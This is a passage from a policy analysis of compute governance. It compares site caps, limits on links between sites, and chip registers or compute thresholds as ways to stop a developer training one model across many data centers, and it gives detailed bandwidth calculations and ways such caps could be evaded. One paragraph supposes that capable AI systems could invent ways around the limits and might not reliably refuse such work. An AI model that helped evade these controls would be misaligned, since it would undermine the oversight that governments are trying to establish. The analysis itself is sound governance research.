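A site cap can work alone only if training across sites is inefficient or developers have few sites. In the example, efficiency would have to stay below about 81% with two sites, 32% with five, 16% with ten and 8% with twenty to keep the run from finishing within six months. If engineers can exceed 81% with two sites, the cap would work only for a developer confined to one site.

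A lower cap would make it harder to split training across sites. At 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, a developer would need 17 sites at 95% efficiency to finish in six months. At 100 per site, it would need more than 1,600 even with no loss of efficiency, and few companies would want to run so many. But a site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing on the outside to distinguish it from other buildings' equipment. A lower cap would therefore weaken the argument that large sites are easy to see, because inspectors could no longer rely on satellites to spot a site several times over the cap.

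Electricity is unlikely to keep the number of sites small enough. An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, put the largest single campuses at 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a distributed network across the United States at 2 to 45 gigawatts. A site capped at 100,000 H100s would need 130 megawatts, so even 2 gigawatts would power 15 of them.

A law could instead limit the number of sites per developer, but that rule would be much less simple. The regulator would have to know who controlled each site and who was renting it, even when a developer spread a training run over several cloud companies.

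## The case for capping the links between sites as well

If a developer can train one model across ten capped sites at nearly full efficiency, a law that counts chips separately at each site is using the wrong measure. The argument for a link cap is that the law should regulate all the connected chips together. Site caps would still limit the computing power at each location, and a link cap would slow traffic between sites until joint training was no longer worthwhile.

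A cap on the links between sites can work only if some data rate is high enough for a site's ordinary business but too low for joint training. The range of such rates is enormous for small groups of chips but much narrower for a site of 100,000 accelerators.

### Limiting the cable, the cluster or the chip

The most direct rule would cap the data rate of every link. A developer could get around it by laying ten links side by side, so the cap would have to apply to the combined rate of all data entering or leaving a site. Governments could introduce such a rule fairly quickly, because it requires different networking equipment but no new chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, give slow cables and physical separation between groups of chips as examples of such measures. A technician can replace a slow cable with a fast one,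 so these measures depend, as they warn, on continued oversight of the building.

Instead of capping the links, a law could count linked sites as a single cluster. The ten sites in the example would then form one cluster of a million H100-equivalents, ten times the cap, and their owner could comply by either slowing the links or shrinking the sites. This rule has the advantage of restricting only developers whose combined capacity exceeds the cap, so a developer with two sites of 50,000 could connect them with as much fiber as it liked. But the rule would have to set a speed above which two sites count as linked, so it would still include a link cap. The regulator would also have to deal with indirect connections. If a developer's site connects to a cloud company's site, which connects to a third company's, a literal reading would count all three as one cluster. Executive Order 14110 also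 counted indirectly connected machines together, but only within a single data center.

Manufacturers could also build the limit into the chips. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND described a "fixed set", in which the manufacturer assigns chips to a group and each chip can communicate fast only with others in that group. Because the limit stays with the chips, nobody would have to find the fiber between sites to enforce it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the connections between accelerators, which could help an outsider confirm which chips make up a cluster and let a regulator limit how many chips connect.

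Chip-level controls would probably require several years of research and manufacturers' cooperation, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues. The world's 20 million existing frontier AI chips would not have them. Changing the rule later would also be difficult. A group would have to contain 100,000 H100s to match the example's cap. If governments then halved the cap, chips already in use would belong to groups twice the legal size.

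### The gap between gradients and text

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart adapted the fixed set to chips already in use. Their design leaves fast connections within a small group of chips and puts slow networking equipment between the group and everything else. This is meant to let the group do *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users, while making it useless for a large training run.

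They worked through an example with groups of 128 H100s. Meta used that many for each copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its pre-training, and a group of that size is also large enough for efficient inference. In synchronous data-parallel training, each group would send and receive a full gradient at every step, about 810 gigabytes for 405 billion parameters. A step took about 6.2 seconds:

810 gigabytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes a second, in each direction

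Inference needs far less, because only text goes in and out. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of users' text a second, so 128 might read 40,000. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them:

40,000 tokens a second × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes a second

Scher and Thiergart wanted a high estimate of the bandwidth that inference needs, so they used the chips' speed at processing input, which is about five times their speed at generating answers. Even by that estimate, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

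Low-communication training narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a group could train alone for 100 steps between exchanges and compress each update 100-fold. They based this on published tests, mostly with small models, and acknowledged that multiplying the two reductions gives a rough estimate. Together they reduce communication 10,000-fold, so a group would need to send about 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart suggested a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction. That is about one and a half times what text inference needs but about a hundredth of what the low-communication run needs, so the run would take roughly 100 times as long.

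A developer might try pipeline parallelism between groups instead. Scher and Thiergart checked this for a chain of 128 groups and a model designed to pass on unusually small activations. With links of 1 megabit a second, the chain could process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the developer compressed the activations 100-fold. Meta's actual run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

The limit would also make it slow to load models. A group must load a model into memory before it can do inference, and at 1 megabit a second the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore proposed a physical switch that occasionally opens a fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits a second, a typical speed inside a data center, loading would take about 16 seconds. A developer could misuse the connection to exchange gradients, but at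 6.2 seconds a step, each group would take about 28,000 steps between openings, far more than the 100 that Scher and Thiergart assumed.

An inspector or a camera can also check the switch's position without seeing the code, the data or the model. Inspectors would still have to rule out hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, since a link no faster than a 5G phone's could be enough for joint training.

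### From 128 chips to a whole campus

The 1-megabit limit was meant to keep groups inside one building from training together, not to restrict links between campuses. A site cap, by contrast, allows a developer to train on everything at the site. Combining a site cap with a link cap would move the slow connection from the edge of each group to the edge of each campus, so the limit's effect on training would have to be recalculated.

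Inference traffic grows with the number of chips, because more chips serve more users. The gradient a site sends out during training stays the same size, because a site that holds hundreds of copies of a model can average their gradients internally and send a single set. With Scher and Thiergart's figures and an exchange every 620 seconds, the two kinds of traffic are equal at about 20,000 H100s. Any bandwidth limit that let a larger site use all its chips for text inference would also let it take part in the training run.

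A larger site also completes its steps faster, so it might need to exchange updates more often than that. In the ten-site example, at 10 million tokens per step, one site completes 100 steps in about 150 seconds. Its update is 2 terabytes, or 20 gigabytes after 100-fold compression.

If the law allowed 1 megabit a second for every 128 chips, the whole site could use about 780 megabits a second. Sending 20 gigabytes would then take about 205 seconds. If the site computed while it was sending, its chips would be busy about 74% of the time. The ten sites would finish the run in about 40 days, compared with 29 at full efficiency, so the same allowance per chip that was supposed to make training 100 times slower would make it about a third slower. This estimate counts only the time spent waiting, not any loss in learning from less frequent synchronization.

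| Data rate in and out of each site | Where the figure comes from | Time to send a full gradient (2 terabytes) | Time to send a compressed update (20 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 terabits a second | Microsoft's AI WAN, as announced in 2025 | 0.04 seconds | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 25 gigabits a second | Threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | About 11 minutes | About 6 seconds |
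| 780 megabits a second | Scher and Thiergart's limit, scaled up to 100,000 H100s | About 5.7 hours | About 3.4 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | Scher and Thiergart's limit, applied to a whole site | About 185 days | About 44 hours |

Capping links at any of the three lower rates in the table would end ordinary synchronous training between sites, the method Google used for Gemini Ultra. Low-communication training is harder to stop. Only a cap of 1 megabit a second would make it hopeless, but a site of 100,000 H100s would need more than 500 times that rate to serve text with all its chips.

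A regulator could deal with this by setting different limits for different sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest basing the limit on the declared use of each group of chips. A site that only trained models could receive its data in advance and operate under a very low limit, while a site that served customers would get more bandwidth and closer monitoring. The regulator would then need to know what each site was for, and a site cap was attractive partly because it didn't require this. Alternatively, the law could retain Scher and Thiergart's small groups within the inference sites, which would prevent those sites from training even on their own.

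Loading a new model is easier at this scale because a site needs to receive only one copy, which it can then distribute over its own network. At 780 megabits a second, a 2-terabyte model would arrive in under six hours, so the site could do without a special channel for this.

### The networked-cluster definition

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how a law might count linked machines as one cluster. It would require owners to register any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and to accept monitoring. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives the definition in full. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

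- They are "physically co-located".
- The bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

Each of the ten sites in the example is thousands of times larger than the 16-H100 threshold, so co-location is enough to cover it, whatever fiber it has. But co-location does not determine whether two sites should be counted together.

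The bandwidth condition would join them. WhiteFiber's link has more than 5,000 times the threshold bandwidth, and Microsoft's has 16,000 times. Because the definition adds up the bandwidth, a developer gains nothing by replacing one fast cable with many slow ones. The condition is less clear for two sites that have no dedicated link but both have fast connections to the public internet, because the definition doesn't specify whether inspectors should count the capacity of the equipment or the traffic that passes between the sites.

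The joint-work condition is the broadest because it covers training across sites at any speed. It is also the hardest to check, because an inspector has to find out what the chips are computing. MIRI acknowledges this weakness. The original definition already prohibited unregistered groups of chips from training together, but the owner of one small group could deny that it was part of a larger one.

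According to MIRI, the drafters chose 25 gigabits a second as a compromise: it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so ordinary people would never cross it by accident, but slower than the connections AI hardware normally uses. They did not derive it from the needs of low-communication training, and researchers have trained models over much slower connections. Scher and Thiergart cite a billion-parameter model that Ryabinin and colleagues trained with 500 megabits a second between workers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that one current combination of methods cuts the bandwidth needed 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism. For Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 H100s, that would reduce the requirement from about 1,050 gigabits a second to about 10.5, well under the threshold.

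This matters less in the draft treaty, because every large site has to register because of its size and a separate limit on total training computation applies wherever the chips are. The bandwidth condition mainly helps to catch small groups that would otherwise escape registration. A law that used the same condition to stop ten large sites from training together would depend on it much more. But a link cap of 25 gigabits a second would hardly slow the run in the example, since each site could send its compressed update in about 6 seconds and then train for another two minutes before the next exchange.

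MIRI has already changed the definition once. In 2025 it was based only on computing capacity. In April 2026, after simulating how well training would work on many small groups of chips, MIRI added accelerator memory, so that a cluster now also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. MIRI expects the change to make a hidden network considerably more expensive and easier to detect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends thresholds for both memory and computing power. The change doesn't affect the ten large sites, which were already over the old limit, but it shows that a threshold based on one measure of a cluster can need revision within a year.

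### Whether the limit can keep up

Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that limits on connections will stay useful for long. They cite Google DeepMind research in which training across groups of chips needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models. They also worry that a developer could split a large run into pieces that each obey the limit, and that regulators would struggle to connect the pieces afterward. They recommend such limits only alongside measures that track or restrict total computation.

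Cutting data transfer a hundredfold is enough to get under a threshold of 25 gigabits a second, but not under Scher and Thiergart's limit, which already allows for a 10,000-fold cut. Scher and Thiergart say governments can lower the limit if training methods improve further, and they think training is unlikely ever to need as little data transfer as text inference does. That seems reasonable for groups of 128 chips, because training methods would have to improve by another factor of about 150 to need so little.

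A link cap has to leave enough bandwidth for inference, but that requirement could shrink. Scher and Thiergart expect that text could be compressed from 17 bits per token to less than one. At one bit per token, a site of 100,000 H100s could serve text at full capacity with about 31 megabits a second. If links were capped at that rate, sending a 20-gigabyte update would take about 85 minutes, after 150 seconds of training. Efficiency would drop to about 3%, and the developer would do better to train at one site than at all ten.

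So a link cap could limit training even across large sites that also serve customers, provided that they handled only text and compressed it well, but the margin would be thin. If the developer could train for 500 steps between exchanges instead of 100, efficiency would recover to about 15%, and ten sites would come close to finishing the run in six months. One more such improvement would defeat the cap, and the regulator could not lower it in response without disrupting service to customers. Allowing images and video would also remove the margin, because they need far more bandwidth than text and the cap would have to be raised. Scher and Thiergart suggest barring many groups of chips from producing them, which they admit would be costly.

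Lowering the limit also depends on the regulator noticing in time. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* questions whether bandwidth limits would slow AI research at all once developers have AI systems that can invent new algorithms quickly. Scher and Thiergart share part of this concern. They suggest that governments could require AI systems to refuse work that would help violate international agreements, such as research into ways around the limits, but they think it may be very hard to make a highly capable system reliably follow such a rule.

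A change in how developers train models could be a bigger problem for a link cap than better compression. Scher and Thiergart point out that most of the computation might one day go into generating text for a model to learn from, and only a small share into updating its parameters. Sites could then divide the text generation among themselves and send each other mainly text, which a link cap is designed to let through.

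## The case for counting chips and total computation instead

Neither a site cap nor a link cap limits how many chips a developer owns or how long it runs them. Supporters of the third position want governments to regulate both directly, by keeping a register of AI chips and their owners and by limiting or licensing the total number of operations used to train a model.

At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the example's run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 700 million H100-hours. To finish it within six months, a developer needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents at a single site, and more if it spreads them out, because distance can only reduce what the chips achieve. A law that limited the developer to 150,000 in total would therefore keep it from finishing in time, wherever it put the chips and however much fiber it laid. (If the developer trained with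 8-bit numbers, the limit would have to be about half as high.)

Some laws already set thresholds based on the total operations used to train a model. Rahman lists the EU's AI Act, which requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, which requires transparency and incident reports from developers of models above 10²⁶. A developer can't escape either law by splitting a run across sites. But the EU relies on developers' self-reported figures, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU has no independent technical way to check them.

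### Checking a total

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one way to check, called compute accounting. The owner of a data center records what its chips do, and a verifier reruns a sample of the declared work to check that the records are accurate. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

The threshold determines how accurate the records must be. An owner of a million H100-equivalents has about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁷ operations would use 8% of them, so reliable records of 95% of the year's work would rule out a hidden one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ operations. The same chips could complete a run of that size in 42 minutes, or 0.008% of a year, and no owner is likely to keep records complete enough to rule that out. A limit on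 total computation is therefore much easier to verify when it is close to the largest runs developers can carry out than when it is far below them.

Rerunning is also hard to arrange between rival countries, because it requires a data center that both sides trust with secret code. Chips that metered their own operations would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, but their records don't cover chips that developers run in their own buildings, and no one adds up a customer's use across several providers.

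Like site caps, thresholds also go out of date because algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency roughly triples each year, so a limit of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁶ after one year to keep its effect. Developers can also improve an existing model with a small amount of extra training, or train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

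Scher and Thiergart's main reason for tracking chips is that smaller sites matter once developers can combine them. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 data centers with 5,000 each, and they think a government determined to break an agreement would accept a cost 30% higher than at one site. A regulator would then need to know about every site of 5,000 chips, which are much harder to find than a campus of 100,000. This objection is weaker against a cap on sites that everyone already knows about.

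Scher and Thiergart also point out that most data centers have little to do with AI. In 2024, more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to other work. Some facilities run classified networks that no government would willingly open to foreign inspectors, and inspectors who did get in would still be looking for AI chips.

Chips are easier to track from manufacture because few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant factories. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for the most advanced lithography, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. A regulator could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its data center. They expect this to keep working if governments lower their thresholds, whereas searches for buildings would begin to fail. Of the eight proposals they compare,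 seven include a register of chip locations and five restrict bandwidth or latency.

Even so, Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers. They think monitoring data centers alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where the regulator deals with mostly law-abiding companies rather than a rival state.

### One owner or many contributors

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that people often confuse. In *distributed* training, one organization coordinates chips at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In *decentralized* training, many contributors supply the chips and no central organization is in charge. Their example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained on chips from many contributors, although they acknowledge that no project has yet eliminated central coordination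 entirely.

Site caps and link caps target distributed training. A regulator can hold the coordinating company responsible and order it to stop. The harder problem is *compute structuring*, Kryś and colleagues' term for a developer dividing a run among cloud providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount. A register of owners would not reveal this, because it would list the cloud companies and not their customer. The regulator would also need the providers to verify their customers' identities and share records of what each one used.

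With fully decentralized training, there might be nobody to order to stop, and no contributor would need to own enough chips to reach a site cap or a limit on ownership. It could also let more people build advanced models, which Kryś and colleagues see as both a risk and a possible check on the power of a few companies. They still expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because low-communication methods change how developers can use chips without reducing how many they need, and large companies can adopt the same methods. They therefore think controls on chip exports remain useful.

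### Rahman's comparison of the alternatives

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how well developers could train on many small groups of chips joined by ordinary internet connections. He found that training this way could exceed the thresholds in the EU and California laws and in the draft treaty. He estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations over connections of 100 megabits a second would cost about three times as much as training in one cluster. Developers have no reason to pay that now, but he thinks some might if regulation became strict enough.

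Rahman fitted the estimate's main efficiency factors to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated them up to 300-fold in model size and 250-fold in the number of copies. The largest real run of this kind that he cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1/2,000 as many as the run in the example. He also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text and up to two years to train, though he finds that six months would still be enough to pass the thresholds. He considers that general finding robust but his exact figures above 10²⁶ operations very uncertain.

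The ten large sites in the example should do considerably better than his small groups. Most of the loss in his simulations comes from averaging many copies that have drifted apart. If each site kept its own copies identical, only ten versions would need averaging, which is within the range of the experiments. However, the example's model is about 60 times larger than any model in those experiments.

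Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against private organizations and against states, and by the burden they would place on everyone else. Ansari rated how soon governments could use some of the same measures.

| Measure | Against private organizations (Rahman) | Against states (Rahman) | Burden on others (Rahman) | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | Speculative inside chips, near-term outside them |
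| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | Not rated |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Near-term |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Not rated |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Not rated |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Usable now (inspections in general) |

Rahman recommends the last four. He favors a chip register because inefficient training needs more chips in total, and the extra chips are harder to leave unregistered. Whistleblower programs benefit because many locations require more staff. Both advantages would be smaller against ten big sites, which would need few extra chips and only ten crews. But a regulator that already knew about the sites would have less to discover.

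### Bandwidth caps on known campuses

Rahman advises against bandwidth caps, and says in his main text that developers could easily evade caps on AI sites. But his table rates them highly against private organizations. His detailed objections mostly concern ordinary internet service. He argues that there are too many broadband customers to audit, and that slowing household connections far below today's speeds would be politically unacceptable. He adds that fast internet costs almost nothing compared with the chips it would connect.

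The first two objections don't apply to a campus with a terabit link. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a regulator would have few parties to audit. A cap on their campuses wouldn't affect households, since the average American download speed that Rahman cites, 310 megabits a second, is less than a millionth of what Microsoft announced for its AI network. The point about cost applies only in part. The links Microsoft and Meta have built are major investments, but low-communication training between ten sites would need only an inexpensive connection.

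Rahman's technical objection, that developers can adapt to slower links, applies at least as strongly to large campuses. A cap of 780 megabits a second would make the training run in the example only about a third slower. A much lower cap could work, since in Rahman's simulations, cutting each connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second raises the cost of a 10²⁵-operation run about 90-fold. But a cap that low could also disrupt a large site's ordinary business.

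Ansari finds no published analysis of what rate would prevent frontier training but still allow legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart's calculation for groups of 128 chips is only a partial answer.

### The registers that exist today

Supporters of site and link caps can reply that governments don't yet have the registers needed to count chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department's export records show how many chips companies have shipped over time, but not how many each site holds now. Only foreign data centers with a special authorization have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The department's export bureau also has a small budget and outdated technology.

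Avellar and Grunewald still think several improvements are possible within about a year. One would check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers, since a signal can't travel faster than light. They rate this method as highly effective but new to export enforcement. Physical inspections are better established, but they take a lot of labor and can fail. In 2026, for example, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme that included deceiving inspectors.

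Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require chips' locations to be verified through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's annual defense bill would include it. It was still under negotiation in mid-November. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

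The Chip Security Act would still leave a large gap, because it would not count chips at U.S. sites such as Microsoft's in Wisconsin and Atlanta or Meta's in Ohio. The committee version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) covers only chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, and it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. A whistleblower bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, is further along. The Senate passed it on May 20, 2026, and sent it to the House, California Insider reported. It would reward people who report chip smuggling, but it doesn't cover unauthorized training.

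A government could introduce a site cap before completing a national register, because inspectors would need to count chips only at the largest sites. It could then keep the cap as a safeguard against mistakes in the register. Baker, Kulp and colleagues make a similar argument for using several verification methods at once in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six methods, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, that would work largely independently, so one could catch a violation that another missed. They caution that many of the technical methods don't exist yet.

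Link caps fit into such a combination more easily than site caps do. Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits one of the more promising ways to show that registered chips are not taking part in a large training run. Site caps would make inspection harder in one respect. Scher and Thiergart want governments to gather chips into fewer data centers, where they are easier to watch, and the draft treaty relies on the same approach. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would instead split a campus of a million into ten sites, and inspectors would have to monitor all of them.

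## Bandwidth and delay when sites synchronize at every step

To train one model synchronously, ten capped sites must average their full gradients at every step. The bandwidth this requires is simple to calculate, and companies and universities have tested parts of that calculation on real chips.

### What each site has to send

Engineers call the averaging an *all-reduce*. In the usual ring arrangement, each of the ten sites cuts its gradient into ten pieces. In every round, a site passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After nine rounds, each site holds the finished total for one piece. Nine more rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring until every site has all ten. A site therefore sends a tenth of a gradient 18 times. For n sites:

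data sent per site per step = 2(n − 1)/n × gradient size

Each site also receives this much. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, showed that participants can't send and receive less than this if they add the gradients themselves. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes network devices that could do the adding instead, by combining the incoming updates and copying the outgoing ones. In the ten-site example, each site would then send one gradient and receive one, rather than 1.8 each way.

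The example's gradient is 2 terabytes, so without such devices each site sends 3.6 terabytes, or 28.8 terabits, per step. The bandwidth this requires depends on how long a step lasts. Suppose each step uses 60 million tokens, shared among the sites. At six operations per parameter per token, a step takes 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations. Ten sites at 40% utilization perform about 4 × 10²⁰ a second, so they finish a step in about 0.91 seconds:

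28.8 terabits ÷ 0.91 seconds ≈ 32 terabits a second out of each site, and as much in

If data travels both ways around the ring, each site sends 16 terabits a second to each of its two neighbors. Meta gets 51.2 terabits a second from one pair of fibers, so a single pair to each neighbor would be enough.

The size of the model makes no difference to this result, as long as the model is dense. Doubling the parameters doubles the gradient, but it also doubles the computation in each step. With 16-bit gradients, the formula simplifies to:

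bits per second per site ≈ 5.3 × (n − 1) × operations per second at one site ÷ tokens per step

Two sites would need 3.5 terabits a second each, and twenty would need about 67 each. Lowering the cap hardly changes the bandwidth each site needs if the developer builds more sites to compensate. A hundred sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 35 terabits a second each, so the developer would pay for ten times as many connections of roughly the same size.

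### Batch size, overlap and sparse models

Some large runs use batches of around 60 million tokens, far more than the one to ten million in a typical step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts DeepSeek-V3's largest batch at 63 million tokens. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta in which 98,000 H100s trained a dense model of several trillion parameters, with steps of about 20 seconds. At the reported speed, each step would process about 75 million tokens if the model had two trillion parameters, or 30 million if it had five trillion.

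Larger batches make steps longer, which reduces the bandwidth needed, but beyond the *critical batch size*, extra tokens improve the gradient too little to justify the computation. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that this limit grows with the amount of training text, and both it and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) find that model size hardly affects it. A formula quoted in *Power Lines*, 22.91 × D^0.47 for D tokens, would put the example's limit at about 110 million tokens, though this is a very long extrapolation because the formula comes from a model with only 302 million parameters. Each site would need about 17 terabits a second with batches of 110 million tokens, and about 190 with batches of 10 million.

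The chips can keep computing while they exchange data. The backward pass runs from the model's last layer to its first, so a site can send the last layer's gradient while it is still computing the earlier ones. The figure of 32 terabits a second assumes perfect overlap, with the link busy throughout the step. The backward pass is about two-thirds of the computation, so an exchange that had to fit inside it would need about 47 terabits a second. The window is shorter still if the chips add up gradients from several small batches. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) points out that a layer's gradient is then complete only after the last batch.

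A real run would therefore fall somewhere between the two efficiency columns below. Both allow for 45 milliseconds of delay in the fiber.

| Data rate out of each site | Time to send 28.8 terabits | Efficiency with perfect overlap | Efficiency with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 terabits a second | 0.07 seconds | 100% | 89% |
| 136 terabits a second | 0.21 seconds | 100% | 78% |
| 32 terabits a second | 0.9 seconds | 96% | 49% |
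| 10 terabits a second | 2.9 seconds | 31% | 24% |
| 5 terabits a second | 5.8 seconds | 16% | 14% |
| 1 terabit a second | 29 seconds | 3% | 3% |

The top two rates are what Microsoft announced for its AI network and what WhiteFiber sells between two data centers.

Two common choices would raise the bandwidth requirement. Training with 8-bit numbers halves the length of a step, so it doubles the bandwidth needed unless the developer also shrinks the gradients. A *mixture-of-experts* model raises the requirement much more, because its gradient covers all of its specialized parts, called experts, even though each token passes through only a few of them. Epoch AI assumes a model with 18 times as many parameters as any one token uses. With that ratio and the same computation per token, the example would need about 570 terabits a second per site.

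### Why distance matters less

A signal takes 2.5 milliseconds to cross each 500 km link, so 18 rounds take 45 milliseconds, or 5% of a step. Doubling every distance to 1,000 km would add another 45 milliseconds, while halving the bandwidth from 32 to 16 terabits a second would add 900 milliseconds.

The delay depends mainly on the total length of the ring, because the data goes around it almost twice. With a hundred small sites on the same 5,000 km ring, the fiber would add about 50 milliseconds of delay, and the extra switches would add a few more. So a lower cap would not make delay a serious obstacle unless it also spread the sites over a longer ring.

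Delay can, however, reduce the bandwidth that a link delivers. A sender has to keep track of data until the receiver confirms its arrival, and a network card can track only a limited amount. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Harvard, gives the example of a card that can have about 2 megabytes in transit per connection when it spreads the data over several routes. At a delay of one millisecond, this limits the connection to 16 gigabits a second. Engineers can raise the total bandwidth by opening more connections in parallel, and a site with 100,000 chips has plenty of network cards. Better equipment also helps. Nvidia's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* reports that the company's own product achieved up to 1.9 times the all-reduce bandwidth of ordinary Ethernet over 10 km.

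Delay ultimately limits how much computation a training run can do in a given time. Batches can't grow indefinitely, so adding chips shortens steps until a step takes no longer than the delay. In their theoretical model of a single cluster, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this limit at about 10³¹ operations for a three-month run, 10,000 times the size of the example's run. Long fiber would lower the limit, but a step of 0.91 seconds is still about 20 times the example's delay.

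### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI studied a much larger case: whether a developer short of electricity could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over many sites. Its design connects 23 sites near underused gas power plants in the eastern United States with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. Even the smallest, at about 300 megawatts, would have about 275,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the example's cap.

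The design is for a mixture-of-experts model that uses four trillion of its 72 trillion parameters for each token. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, a step takes 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wanted each exchange to add no more than 5% to that, even if communication didn't overlap with computation at all, so it chose links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) a second between neighbors. That is 15 times what Microsoft has announced, but less than Meta's planned links between regions. Sending the gradient takes about 190 milliseconds, and delay in the fiber adds only 24 milliseconds because the data travels both ways around the ring at once. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer. If communication overlapped perfectly with computation, about 230 terabits a second on each link would be enough.

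Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for burying the fiber and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the computing hardware about $150 billion. The network estimate looks low, because it has no entry for the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. The network would need about 345,000 transceivers, each carrying 800 gigabits a second. If each cost $10,000, they would add about $3.5 billion. Even then, the network would cost less than 2% as much as the buildings and hardware.

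Epoch AI's batch size may also be optimistic. The formula quoted in *Power Lines* gives about 360 million tokens for this amount of text, a third as many. Steps would then last about 1.6 seconds, and exchanges that don't overlap with computation would add about 14% to the length of the run instead of 5%. A developer could avoid most of that delay by overlapping the two.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus if they can get enough power for it. With more links, there are more failures, and the software for scheduling, synchronizing and saving the run is more complicated. A developer would also need permits in several states. One campus is also safer because future training methods might need more communication than long links can carry.

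### Tests on real chips

Nvidia has published the most direct measurement. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in one data center, and then on the same number split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The chips in each data center combined their gradients, then sent the result to the other site in chunks while they kept computing. The split run ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the time light needs to travel through 1,000 km of fiber and back, so a delay estimated from the distance on a map can be much too low.

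Nvidia didn't publish the link's bandwidth. If the GPUs were H100s and the batch was between one and ten million tokens, the formula above gives 0.4 to 4 terabits a second. The test is strong evidence that synchronous training tolerates delay, but it doesn't show that anyone can sustain 32 terabits a second between much larger sites.

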